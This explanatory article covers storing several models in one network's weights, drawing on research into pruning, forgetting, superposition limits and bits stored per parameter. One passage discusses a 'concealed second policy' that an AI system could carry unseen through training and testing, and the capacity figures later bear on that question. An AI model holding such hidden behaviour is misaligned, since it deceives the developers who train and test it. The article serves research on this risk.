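# Storing several models in one set of neural network weights, and what it costs

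## What it means to store several models in one set of weights

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, or parameters. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into numbers, multiplies these by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer outputs a label for the photograph, or a probability for each word that might come next. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights, so for practical purposes a file of weights is the model. One such file can hold several models that do different jobs, often with a small loss of accuracy.

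Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At each step, the training program computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure does not reward using as few weights as possible.

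### Slack in a trained network

Trained networks usually have more weights than their task needs. Researchers have shown this by pruning, which removes weights by setting them to zero. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model from Meta, without retraining it. They used SparseGPT, a method that finds dispensable weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The average score on eight question-answering tests fell from 74.0% to 67.5%, where guessing would give about 34%. Removing half of the layers instead lowered the score to 35.4%, so the dispensable weights are scattered throughout the network rather than grouped in whole layers.

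Slack also depends on how much the network has learned. Xu and colleagues trained the same design on 200 billion tokens, far less text than Meta used. That model lost only 3.2 points to the same treatment, from 68.6% to 65.4%. With a different pruning method and retraining on another 50 billion tokens, it reached 68.1%, though some of that recovery may come from learning from the extra text rather than from repairing the damage done by pruning.

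Larger networks seem to have more spare capacity on some measures. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and channels, which are groups of weights that work together. The average score of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, fell from 72.1% to 71.1% with a fifth of these parts removed and to 66.5% with half removed. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 65.4% to 47.6% with half removed. But the larger model's score on mathematical word problems fell much further than its average, from 58.3% to 37.8%.

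The perplexity results are less consistent. In *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed half the individual weights from nine models. Perplexity rose from 3.88 to 4.79 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 5.12 to 6.19 in the much smaller LLaMA-2-7B, an increase in loss of about 0.2 in both cases. It rose more in LLaMA-3-70B (2.86 to 5.18) than in LLaMA-3-8B (6.14 to 8.17). Beyond half, the spare capacity runs out quickly. In *ROSE*, Su and Wang (2026) pruned LLaMA3-8B with SparseGPT and measured a perplexity of 15 with 60% of the weights removed, 40 with 70% and 203 with 80%.

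The surplus exists before training as well as after it. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) showed that networks with random starting weights contain small subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. Pruning discards the surplus, whereas *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) proposed using it to store other models.

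### Packing, separate copies and multi-task learning

Packing means storing two or more models in one set of weights so that a user can run each of them. The word comes from *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017), which put up to four image-classification tasks into one network. The host is the model or task that the network openly serves, and a packed model is any other model stored in the same weights.

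An alternative is to keep a separate network for each task. Training one network then cannot make another worse, but storage grows with every task. Four networks of the kind Mallya and Lazebnik used take up 2,173 megabytes, while their single network with four tasks takes up 595.

Multi-task learning also uses a single network, but for a different reason. The designer trains it on all the tasks together in the hope that they will share features, the intermediate patterns a network learns to detect. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) lists several ways this can help, following earlier work by Rich Caruana and Sebastian Ruder. Each task supplies extra examples of the features it shares with the others, and a feature that one task needs may be easy to learn from another. The quirks of individual tasks also average out.

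Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on another, and it is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Interference is the harm that one task or stored model does to another through the weights they share. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w*, task A has the loss (*w* − 2)², and task B has the loss (*w* + 1)². Trained alone, A can reach a loss of zero at *w* = 2, and B can do so at *w* = −1. Training on both at once leads to *w* = 0.5, where each has a loss of 2.25. If both losses were lowest at *w* = 2, sharing the weight would not raise either loss, and B's examples would help to find the value for A.

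Two tasks can interfere with each other when they share all of a network's weights, and giving each task its own selection of weights can prevent this. *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks* (2019) paired finding names in text with a loosely related task, predicting each word's position in its sentence. Name-finding scored 71.05 alone and 61.62 when the two tasks shared all the weights of the network's main layer. It scored 71.46 when each task had its own mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights are switched on.

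Training on one task can help a second task even though training on the second hurts the first, as *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports from fine-tuning experiments in two families of language models. Transfer can also vary within a single subject. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), training on several domains together, rather than on mathematics alone, raised a model's accuracy on 16 of 30 competition mathematics problems and lowered it on 11.

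Packing aims to make each model retrievable as if the others were absent, so the tasks need not be related, and any sharing of features is a bonus. The boundary between packing and sharing is not always sharp. In PackNet, for example, each new task uses the weights of earlier tasks but cannot change them. *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation* (2019) compares full separation with full sharing in a small network with four components. When each of two tasks had two components to itself, the average loss was the same however closely related the tasks were. Letting both tasks use all four components exposed them to positive and negative transfer.

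### Catastrophic forgetting

Most packing methods were first developed to address catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns tasks one after another gets worse at the earlier ones. The usual way to teach a trained network something new is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. In the one-weight network, training on A brings *w* to 2. Training on B alone then moves *w* to −1 and raises A's loss from 0 to 9, because the training no longer includes any of A's examples.

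Cheung and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 50 handwritten-digit tasks in sequence, each with the pixels of the images shuffled in a different order. At the end, its accuracy averaged 61.8% over the ten most recent tasks, compared with about 97% for methods that protect or separate the weights of each task.

Language models can forget just as badly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one at a time. Its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It fell by 11% in a model with a large bank of memory slots, where training changed only the slots that the new fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. Lin and colleagues attribute forgetting to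 tasks sharing weights. Their comparison supports this, although the third model also differed in design and training algorithm.

Models seem to forget less in commercial practice than Lin and colleagues found. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models before and after the further training that developers commonly apply. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after, with a correction for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. Some of the lost answers may still have been in the weights. For example, a model specialised for programming sometimes embedded the answer to a question about presidents in code. Much of the difference from Lin and colleagues' results probably arises because developers train on large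 and varied data, while Lin and colleagues trained on isolated facts.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in a large pretrained robot-control model that learned tasks in sequence through reinforcement learning (training by reward) with LoRA. Replacing the model with a network of 12 million weights caused catastrophic forgetting, as did dropping either reinforcement learning or LoRA.

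### The five costs of packing

A packed network can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a fair comparison needs five measures. For example, a network with a single layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one million weights, which fill four megabytes at four bytes each. Its host task, A, is sorting photographs of animals, and the owner wants to add task B, sorting photographs of flowers. The accuracies in this example are invented, but the storage and computation figures follow from the size of the layer.

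*Loss to the host* is the accuracy the original network loses when its owner makes room for another model. Suppose the network alone gets 90% of the animals right. If the owner prunes half its weights to make room and retrains the rest, and it then gets 89% right, the loss is one percentage point.

The owner now trains the 500,000 free weights on flowers and leaves the animal weights fixed. The packed model gets 82% right, while a separate network with a million weights would get 85%, a shortfall of three points. The shortfall depends on the network used for comparison, since a separate network with only 500,000 weights would be easier to match.

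*Side information* is whatever a packed model needs beyond the shared weights. In this case it is a mask with one bit per weight, or 125 kilobytes, which is 1/32 of the network's size. A separate output layer for flowers would add to it. Some methods instead use a key, which is a random vector, rotation or reordering that picks out one model. By Cheung and colleagues' formulas, a key of random signs for this layer needs 1,000 numbers, and their most compact key needs one. A full rotation needs a million, as many as a second network, so storing it would save no space.

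*The selector* determines which model the network runs. If the user labels each photograph "flowers", the selector needs no weights. Otherwise something has to infer the task from the photograph, which takes weights and sometimes goes wrong. If it picked the wrong model for 5% of flower photographs, accuracy on them could fall by up to five percentage points, however good the packed model was.

The layer performs a million multiplications per input, and selecting one of the stored models can add more computation at run time. A mask adds almost none because it only switches weights on and off. A key of random signs adds 1,000 multiplications, or 0.1%, and a full rotation adds a million, doubling the total. To get both models' answers for the same photograph, the owner has to run the network twice.

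Mallya and Lazebnik report figures for all five. Their host task was ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and they packed in three more tasks, which were identifying bird species, car models and flower types. Pruning three quarters of the host's weights raised its error from 28.42% to 30.87%. The packed network's error was 24.95% on birds, against 22.57% for a separate network, and 15.75% on cars, against 13.97%. The masks for these three tasks added about 34 megabytes to a 537-megabyte network. The user had to name the task, and the masks required no additional computation.

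The first two costs trade off against each other. When Mallya and Lazebnik pruned only half of the host's weights at the start, the host's error was lower, at 29.33%, but the car model had fewer weights to use and its error rose to 18.08%.

### A concealed second policy

A policy is a rule that maps a system's observations to its actions. A concealed second policy is one that an AI system carries but does not show while developers train and test it. In packing terms, the visible behaviour is the host and the concealed policy is a packed model. No user supplies the selector, however, so the network has to compute from its input which policy to follow, and any masks or keys must also fit inside the weights. People disagree about how likely such a policy is to arise. One argument is that training changes weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so if the weights that hold the second policy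 could lower the loss more in some other use, further training will tend to repurpose them and erase the policy. If the network has enough spare capacity to hold the policy without raising the loss, that pressure disappears.

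## Mathematical limits on how many circuits can share a layer

The number of items a layer can store grows exponentially with its width (the number of neurons in it), while the number it can compute grows only about as the square of its width. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a single number. Most results below concern ReLU neurons, which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In this section, capacity means how many features or circuits fit in a given width, where a circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one computation.

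### Storing more features than neurons

A layer of *n* neurons outputs a list of *n* numbers, or a vector in *n*-dimensional space. To record a feature, such as "this text is in French", the network adds a particular vector, called the feature's direction, to that output. If all the directions are at right angles, a weighted sum of the outputs recovers each feature exactly, but *n* dimensions have room for only *n* such directions. Superposition means storing more than *n* features by using directions that overlap slightly. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every other feature present.

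Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. The smallest example stores two features in one number. The network adds 1 for the first feature and subtracts 1 for the second. One ReLU neuron recovers the first feature from the number, and another recovers the second from the number's negative. The scheme fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens less often the rarer they are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a readout without the ReLU leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however sparse the features are.

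In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles. In a layer of *n* neurons, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, or 0.01 when *n* is 10,000. A standard probability bound guarantees at least *e*^(ε²*n*/4) directions whose overlaps all stay below ε. With ε = 0.1 and *n* = 10,000, that is *e*^25, or about 72 billion directions. Doubling the width squares this number. Storing whole networks under random keys relies on the same property and produces similar noise.

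Training cannot reduce this noise much. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a lower limit of (*F* − *d*)/(*d*(*F* − 1)) on the average squared interference between *F* features in *d* dimensions. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, this means a typical interference of just under 0.01. In their measurements, random directions already come within 0.05% of the limit.

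### A counting limit on computation

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing new features takes a much larger network than storing them. It considers networks that receive true-or-false features and output *m'* new ones. In one type of problem, each output is the AND of a specified pair of inputs, which is true only when both are true. In another, the outputs are the inputs in a different order. Ignoring constant factors, both types need at least *m'* log *m'* weights and √(*m'* log *m'*) neurons per layer, so a network with *n* neurons per layer can compute at most *n*²/log *n* features. For 10,000 neurons, *n*²/log *n* is about 7.5 million, and doubling the width raises it slightly less than fourfold.

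The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that one network design has to solve every problem in a family, and that only the weights change between problems. Each problem then needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to distinguish all the problems. For example, there are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 inputs, or about 2^8,530, so a design that can produce every reordering needs weights that hold at least 8,530 bits. For *m'* inputs, the number of bits grows as *m'* log *m'*. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a number that has to be found by experiment, the number of weights must grow at the same rate. A fixed number of layers with *n* neurons each has on the order of *n*² weights, so *n* must grow at least as fast as the square root of *m'* log *m'*. At eight bits per weight, the example needs at least 1,067 weights, so a single layer with 32 inputs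 and 32 neurons, which has 1,024, is too small. The argument does not show that a slightly larger layer would be enough.

A similar limit applies to networks that make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit choose a subset of problems such that the correct answers to any two differ on a large share of the inputs. A network that is right often enough on one of these problems is wrong too often on the others, so each problem still needs its own setting of the weights. The limit on the number of bits keeps the same form for any fixed error rate below one half. Shi and colleagues point out that this error rate must be measured on inputs that switch on one of the requested pairs. Otherwise, a network that always answered "false" could score well when the problem asks for only a few of the possible pairs.

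The limit on bits holds for any wiring and any type of neuron, but only when the order of the outputs is part of the problem. If the order does not matter and the network may make errors, the proven minimum falls to *m'* bits, up to a constant factor. The limit also applies to a design that must be able to solve any problem in the family, and a particular problem may need much less. For example, leaving 1,000 inputs in their original order is one of the 1,000! reorderings, but it takes almost no information to specify. The same reasoning suggests that two unrelated models must divide the information capacity of the weights between them, whereas a packed model that reuses much of the host's computation needs room only for what differs.

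Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √*m'* · log *m'* neurons. For inputs that feed only a few outputs, it works as follows:

1. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The sets of different outputs overlap.
2. Both of the output's inputs go to every neuron in its channel, and each neuron has a bias (a constant added to its sum) of −1. The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both inputs are true. Otherwise it is zero or less, and the ReLU outputs zero.
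3. The network averages over the channel, which dilutes stray signals from overlapping channels.
4. It stores the results in superposition again and rounds away the remaining noise.

Inputs that feed many outputs need different arrangements. The answers are exact, so a network can repeat the process many times without accumulating errors. The basic construction allows only two inputs to be true at once. Allowing *v* true inputs multiplies the width by a factor on the order of *v* · 2^*v* · log *m*, where *m* is the number of inputs. By this formula, ten true inputs need more than a thousand times as much width as two.

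### Computing the AND of every pair

Some specific tasks need a much smaller network than the general limit suggests. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a network that computes the AND of every pair of its *m* inputs. The direct design uses one neuron per pair, which outputs ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), so 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons.

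Their design makes the pairs share neurons. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and reads a random selection of the inputs, each with a weight of 1, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are true. To find the AND of a pair, the readout averages all the neurons that read both inputs. Suppose inputs 3 and 7 are true and the rest false. Every neuron that reads inputs 3 and 7 outputs 1, so the average for this pair is correctly 1. For inputs 3 and 8, the correct answer is 0. Most of the neurons that read this pair do output 0, but any that also read input 7 output 1. If each neuron has a 5% chance of reading any given input, the average comes to about 0.05. In a wider layer, each neuron can read a smaller share of the inputs while every pair still has enough neurons to average over, so the error shrinks.

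For a fixed number of true inputs and a permitted error ε, the width needed grows only as a power of log *m*, divided by ε². If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows as √*m*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Both widths are below Adler and Shavit's limit for the same number of outputs, but they don't contradict it. Computing all pairs in a fixed order is a single problem, so the weights don't have to encode which of many problems to compute.

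These formulas describe very large networks and give little information about networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. With a permitted error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion in the direct design.

Errors also build up when one layer's outputs feed the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with error-correction layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width *m*^(2/3) can then imitate almost any sparse true-or-false circuit of width *m*, meaning one in which few values are true at any time. The network uses two layers for each layer of the circuit. By this rule, a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate a sparse circuit a million wide.

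The width needed also depends on what counts as success. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store *m* features in superposition, of which *k* are true, and use a separate output unit to read the AND of each pair. They therefore measure the width of the stored vector, not the number of units. A strict standard requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, while a looser one requires the probability that every output is right to approach one. The standards differ because the units read the same stored features, so one rare arrangement can make many outputs wrong at once and raise the expected number.

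When *k* is very small compared with *m*, the strict standard needs a width of 16*k* ln *m*, and the looser one 8*k* ln *m*. These widths assume each unit's threshold is halfway between the sums for one and two true inputs. With the best threshold, they fall to 4*k* ln *m* and 2*k* ln *m*. The differences are smaller at moderate sizes. For a million features with ten true, the fuller formulas give widths of about 2,580 and 2,190 with the halfway threshold, and 1,520 and 1,370 with the best one.

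### Fitting whole circuits into one network

A packed model usually has several layers and does more than compute ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the approach to whole networks. They place many small networks inside a large one, provided only a few run on any one input. Several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small network, and different small networks share these neurons. Averaging over the group recovers the value of the small network's neuron, even if other networks disturb some of the group. The large network's weights are the sum of the small networks' contributions.

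Their calculation of how errors spread through several layers turned out to be wrong, because the errors grow too large. A corrected construction limits the overlap, so that neurons from two different circuits have at most one neuron of the large network in common. It fits about

*T* = *D*²/(*z*²*d*²)

circuits of width *d* into a network of width *D* when *z* of them run at once, ignoring constants and logarithms.

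The formula follows from how noise spreads between circuits. In the first layer, the running circuits leak into idle circuits that share their neurons and leave an error of about √(*zd*/*D*) in each. In the second layer, the idle circuits leak back into the running ones. Because an idle circuit's weights remain in the network, these leaks add up over all *T* circuits and multiply the error by about √(*Td*/*D*). The running circuits end up with an error of about √(*zT*) · *d*/*D*. This has to stay well below the size of the signal, so *T* cannot exceed about *D*²/(*zd*²). That limit is based on typical errors. Keeping the error small for every possible combination of running circuits lowers the limit by roughly another factor of *z*, which gives the *z*² in the formula.

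The error in the running circuits grows with the square root of the number of layers. Without the ReLU, the noise would grow much faster. A neuron that serves only idle circuits outputs zero as long as the noise reaching it is small, so most of the noise does not reach the next layer.

A large network with 10,000 neurons per layer can hold 100 circuits of 100 neurons per layer if each circuit has its own neurons. In superposition, it can hold about 10,000 if only one runs at a time, but the formula gives only 100 if ten run at once. Separate neurons are then better, since all 100 circuits can run together without interference. By the looser standard of typical errors, about 1,000 circuits would still fit in superposition with ten running.

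In this example, superposition fits more circuits into a layer than placing them side by side would, but the number of parameters still limits how many fit. Each circuit has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights per layer, so 10,000 circuits have 100 million, the same number as a layer of the large network (10,000 × 10,000). The side-by-side arrangement uses only a million of these and leaves the other 99% at zero, because its circuits have no connections to each other. Superposition fits more circuits by using those weights too. Bushnaq and Mendel summarise this limit as "no superposition in parameter space". As in Adler and Shavit's proof, the limit exists because weights cannot specify more information than the bits they hold.

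With a host and a single packed model, the circuits are few and large, and the constants that the formula omits matter a great deal. If both models are as wide as the network, the formula allows only one. Fitting the second requires room from elsewhere, such as weights the host does not need or computations the two models share.

### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Researchers have mostly used networks with a single computing layer to look for computation in superposition. Those networks provide only a partial test, because the leaks from idle circuits that limit the circuit count first appear in the second layer.

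In the best-known example, which later became the subject of a dispute, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.083 per input. Their network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

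Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network spread its inputs over 1,000 dimensions in random directions and also passed them straight to the output. The directions overlapped slightly, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. This was mathematically equivalent to training a simpler network to produce ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* describes the leaks. Without *M*, the network did no better than it would have by computing half the functions. A network trained with *M* lost its advantage as soon as training continued without *M*. The advantage also grew with the size of *M*, up to a point. The explanation is incomplete, since a hand-built network based on *M* reproduced the pattern but not the full advantage. Shi and colleagues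 add that the curves come from single training runs. Still, the advantage disappeared without *M*, which is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a version that does seem to compute in superposition. This version removes the leaks and changes the loss from the square of each error to its fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one output and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors total 1 and 1.28, which favours neglecting one output, whereas the fourth powers total 1 and about 0.82, which favours spreading the error.

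With squared errors, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what ignoring half of them would give. Each input used its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, much like the random selections in Hänni and colleagues' design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also moved the activity that one input produced to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input. Sharing neurons makes the network's outputs too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

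Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons. In networks trained on squared error, at least one feature could not be reliably recovered by any linear rule, even when no other feature was active. In networks trained on the fourth power of the error, every feature could be recovered with up to four features active in the narrowest networks and up to ten in the widest. Training allowed 42% more active features than an untrained random arrangement at the smallest width, but only 18% more at the largest. Language models are trained on a different loss, and these experiments do not show which solution it leads to.

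Trained networks do not always follow the theoretical designs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all pairwise ANDs. The networks learned a dense circuit whose weights took only two values, whereas the designs use sparse weights to limit interference. Adler and Shavit, however, report that later work found their proposed output channels in small networks after ordinary training. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026), a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the mechanism of a hand-built network.

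Looking for computed features in larger models is harder, because being able to read a feature does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even though nothing in the network depends on those ANDs. They cite one piece of evidence from a real language model and describe it as weak. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, small changes to the internal activations barely changed the output, as one would expect if the layers corrected errors.

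## How many bits a weight holds

Adler and Shavit's counting argument depends on how many bits of information a trained weight holds, which cannot be derived from mathematics alone. Most experiments on language models give estimates between 2 and 4 bits, although computers typically use 16 or 32 bits to store each weight. In this section, capacity means the most information a model can retain about its training data, in bits per parameter.

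A random choice among 200 cities carries log₂ 200 bits of information, or about 7.6. If a model gives the right city a probability of one quarter, specifying the city takes only log₂ 4 = 2 more bits, so the model holds the other 5.6. Researchers measure capacity with invented data because they know exactly how many bits it contains. With real text, a model can predict many words from general knowledge of the language, without having stored that particular text.

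### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, all picked at random from lists of known length. These facts amount to 47.6 bits per person. The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur, which adds about 7 bits per person when there are a million people.

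Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies, mostly using the GPT-2 design. They added up the loss on the names and facts, ignoring filler such as "received mentorship and guidance", and converted it into bits as in the example of the city. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned almost everything if the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. They could answer questions about most of what they had stored after fine-tuning on questions about other people.

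Several things lowered the figure:

- **Fewer exposures.** With 100 presentations of each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit.
- **Low precision.** Rounding the finished model's weights from 16 bits to 8 did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7.
- **Sparse designs.** Capacity was 1.3 times lower in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.
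- **Junk data.** Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared twice. After 100 exposures, the models had stored only a twentieth as much about the people of interest as they did without the junk.

Junk data seems to reduce storage more by slowing learning than by taking up room. After 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored only 1.3 times less than models trained without it had stored after 100. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the twentyfold loss to twofold, and filler that repeated the same few facts did no damage.

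### Random text

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and each sequence carried 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can do better than guessing only by storing the sequences themselves. If a sequence can be specified in 300 bits with the model's help, the model holds the other 404 bits.

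Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total bits stored levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 across individual models. The design's true capacity may be higher, because training does not necessarily find the best weights.

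Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to a model with 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps of full fine-tuning and 3.95 after 256,000. In other runs, they trained only LoRA's small added matrices, which resembles packing a model into a host by changing relatively few numbers. These matrices stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Matrices attached to the layers that process each token separately stored about 50% more than equally large ones attached to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the smallest LoRA matrices stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter, and the total was still rising when training stopped.

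*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for small language-model-style networks that learned random labels. The experiment did not search for the point in training when storage was highest. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the data and training as well as the model.

### Why the two main figures differ

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per weight probably comes from what each method counts. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models on invented biographies and scored them both ways. For models with 16-bit weights, Morris and colleagues' method gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's. The ratio between the published figures, 1.8, is within that range. Morris and colleagues' method counts everything the model retains about each person's text, while Allen-Zhu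 and Li's counts only the name and six facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar did not identify the additional information.

Longer training probably explains less. In a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, a model sees every sequence in a set of 20,000 about 100,000 times, far more often than Allen-Zhu and Li presented their facts. But Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, presented random facts up to 40,000 times and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets. Their stricter test may have kept the figure down, because a model had to recall every fact in the set and partial knowledge did not count.

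Basareh and colleagues nevertheless dispute that the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts. Their smallest successful model for 49,920 facts had only 4,617 weights in its single layer, and the layer's weight count grew far more slowly than the number of facts. However, the model also had an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each person, place or thing in the data. By their formulas, the table contained about 316,000 weights, or 99% of the total, and grew in proportion to the facts. A packed model that could reuse its host's table might need fewer new weights than the 2-bit figure implies, but Basareh and colleagues did not test how storage grows when the table has a fixed size.

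### Unused precision

A weight can hold far more information than training puts into it. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (Ivan, 2022) trained ResNet-18, a small image network, to sort photographs into ten classes. Ivan trained only three of each weight's 32 bits, the sign and the two that most affect the weight's size, and left the other 29 at random values. The network was as accurate as one trained normally.

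Together, the random bits could shift a weight by up to a quarter of its maximum size, and training adjusted the other three bits with those shifts already in place. The result therefore does not mean that someone could overwrite 29 bits of every weight in a finished network without harming it. In two other image networks, which Ivan trained normally, changing the lowest six bits after training made little difference.

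Language models also leave most of their precision unused. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models with 25 million parameters at several precisions and counted bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's way:

| Precision of most weights | Most bits a weight could hold | Bits of facts stored per parameter |
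|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 1.72 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 1.70 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1.22 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The models with weights stored in fewer than 16 bits needed a training schedule that lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) only at the end. With the usual gradual decrease, the models whose weights had three possible values learned facts and then lost most of them, ending at 0.12 to 0.16 bits per weight.

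A network's weights can have unused precision even when the network has little spare learned capacity, which is room for training to add something that the network can use. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models already held 2 bits per parameter and had almost no room for more facts, yet rounding away half of their precision, or eight bits per weight, erased nothing. Training could not use those bits to store more.

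The network multiplies its inputs by the whole weight, and the lowest bits change the product only slightly, so a second model written into those bits would barely affect the output. Someone could store a file there, even one containing another network, but a separate program would have to extract it and load it as a new set of weights. A concealed second policy that has to run inside the original network cannot rely on such a program.

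Much denser storage is mathematically possible if the weights are very precise. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that, ignoring logarithmic factors, √*N* parameters are enough to memorise *N* true-or-false labels. A million arbitrary labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters would have to hold 1,000 bits each. All the experiments described here stored far fewer bits per weight.

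### From bits to parameters

Suppose that a packed model needs 100 megabits of facts that its host does not use. This is 12.5 megabytes, or the biographies of about 1.9 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people. Dividing the number of bits by the capacity gives the number of parameters:

100 million bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter = 50 million parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, storing 100 million bits of information takes 0.5% of a model with 10 billion parameters. At Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits, the share is 0.28%. It rises to 1% if training presents each fact only 100 times, and to 1.4% if the owner rounds a fully trained model to 4 bits. In the worst case with junk data, at a twentieth of a bit per parameter, the share would be 20%, although more training on the same facts would reduce it.

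The 50 million parameters are a share of the total capacity and need not be a separate block of weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer of a nearly full model, the model could lose much more than that layer's share of the facts, which suggests that each fact depends on weights in many layers. The calculation also leaves out side information, such as a mask of up to one bit per weight.

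The host may lose some of its own knowledge, depending on how full it is. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store 20 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, but developers train large models on much more text. If the host is already full, the packed facts would presumably displace about 0.5% of the knowledge it stores.

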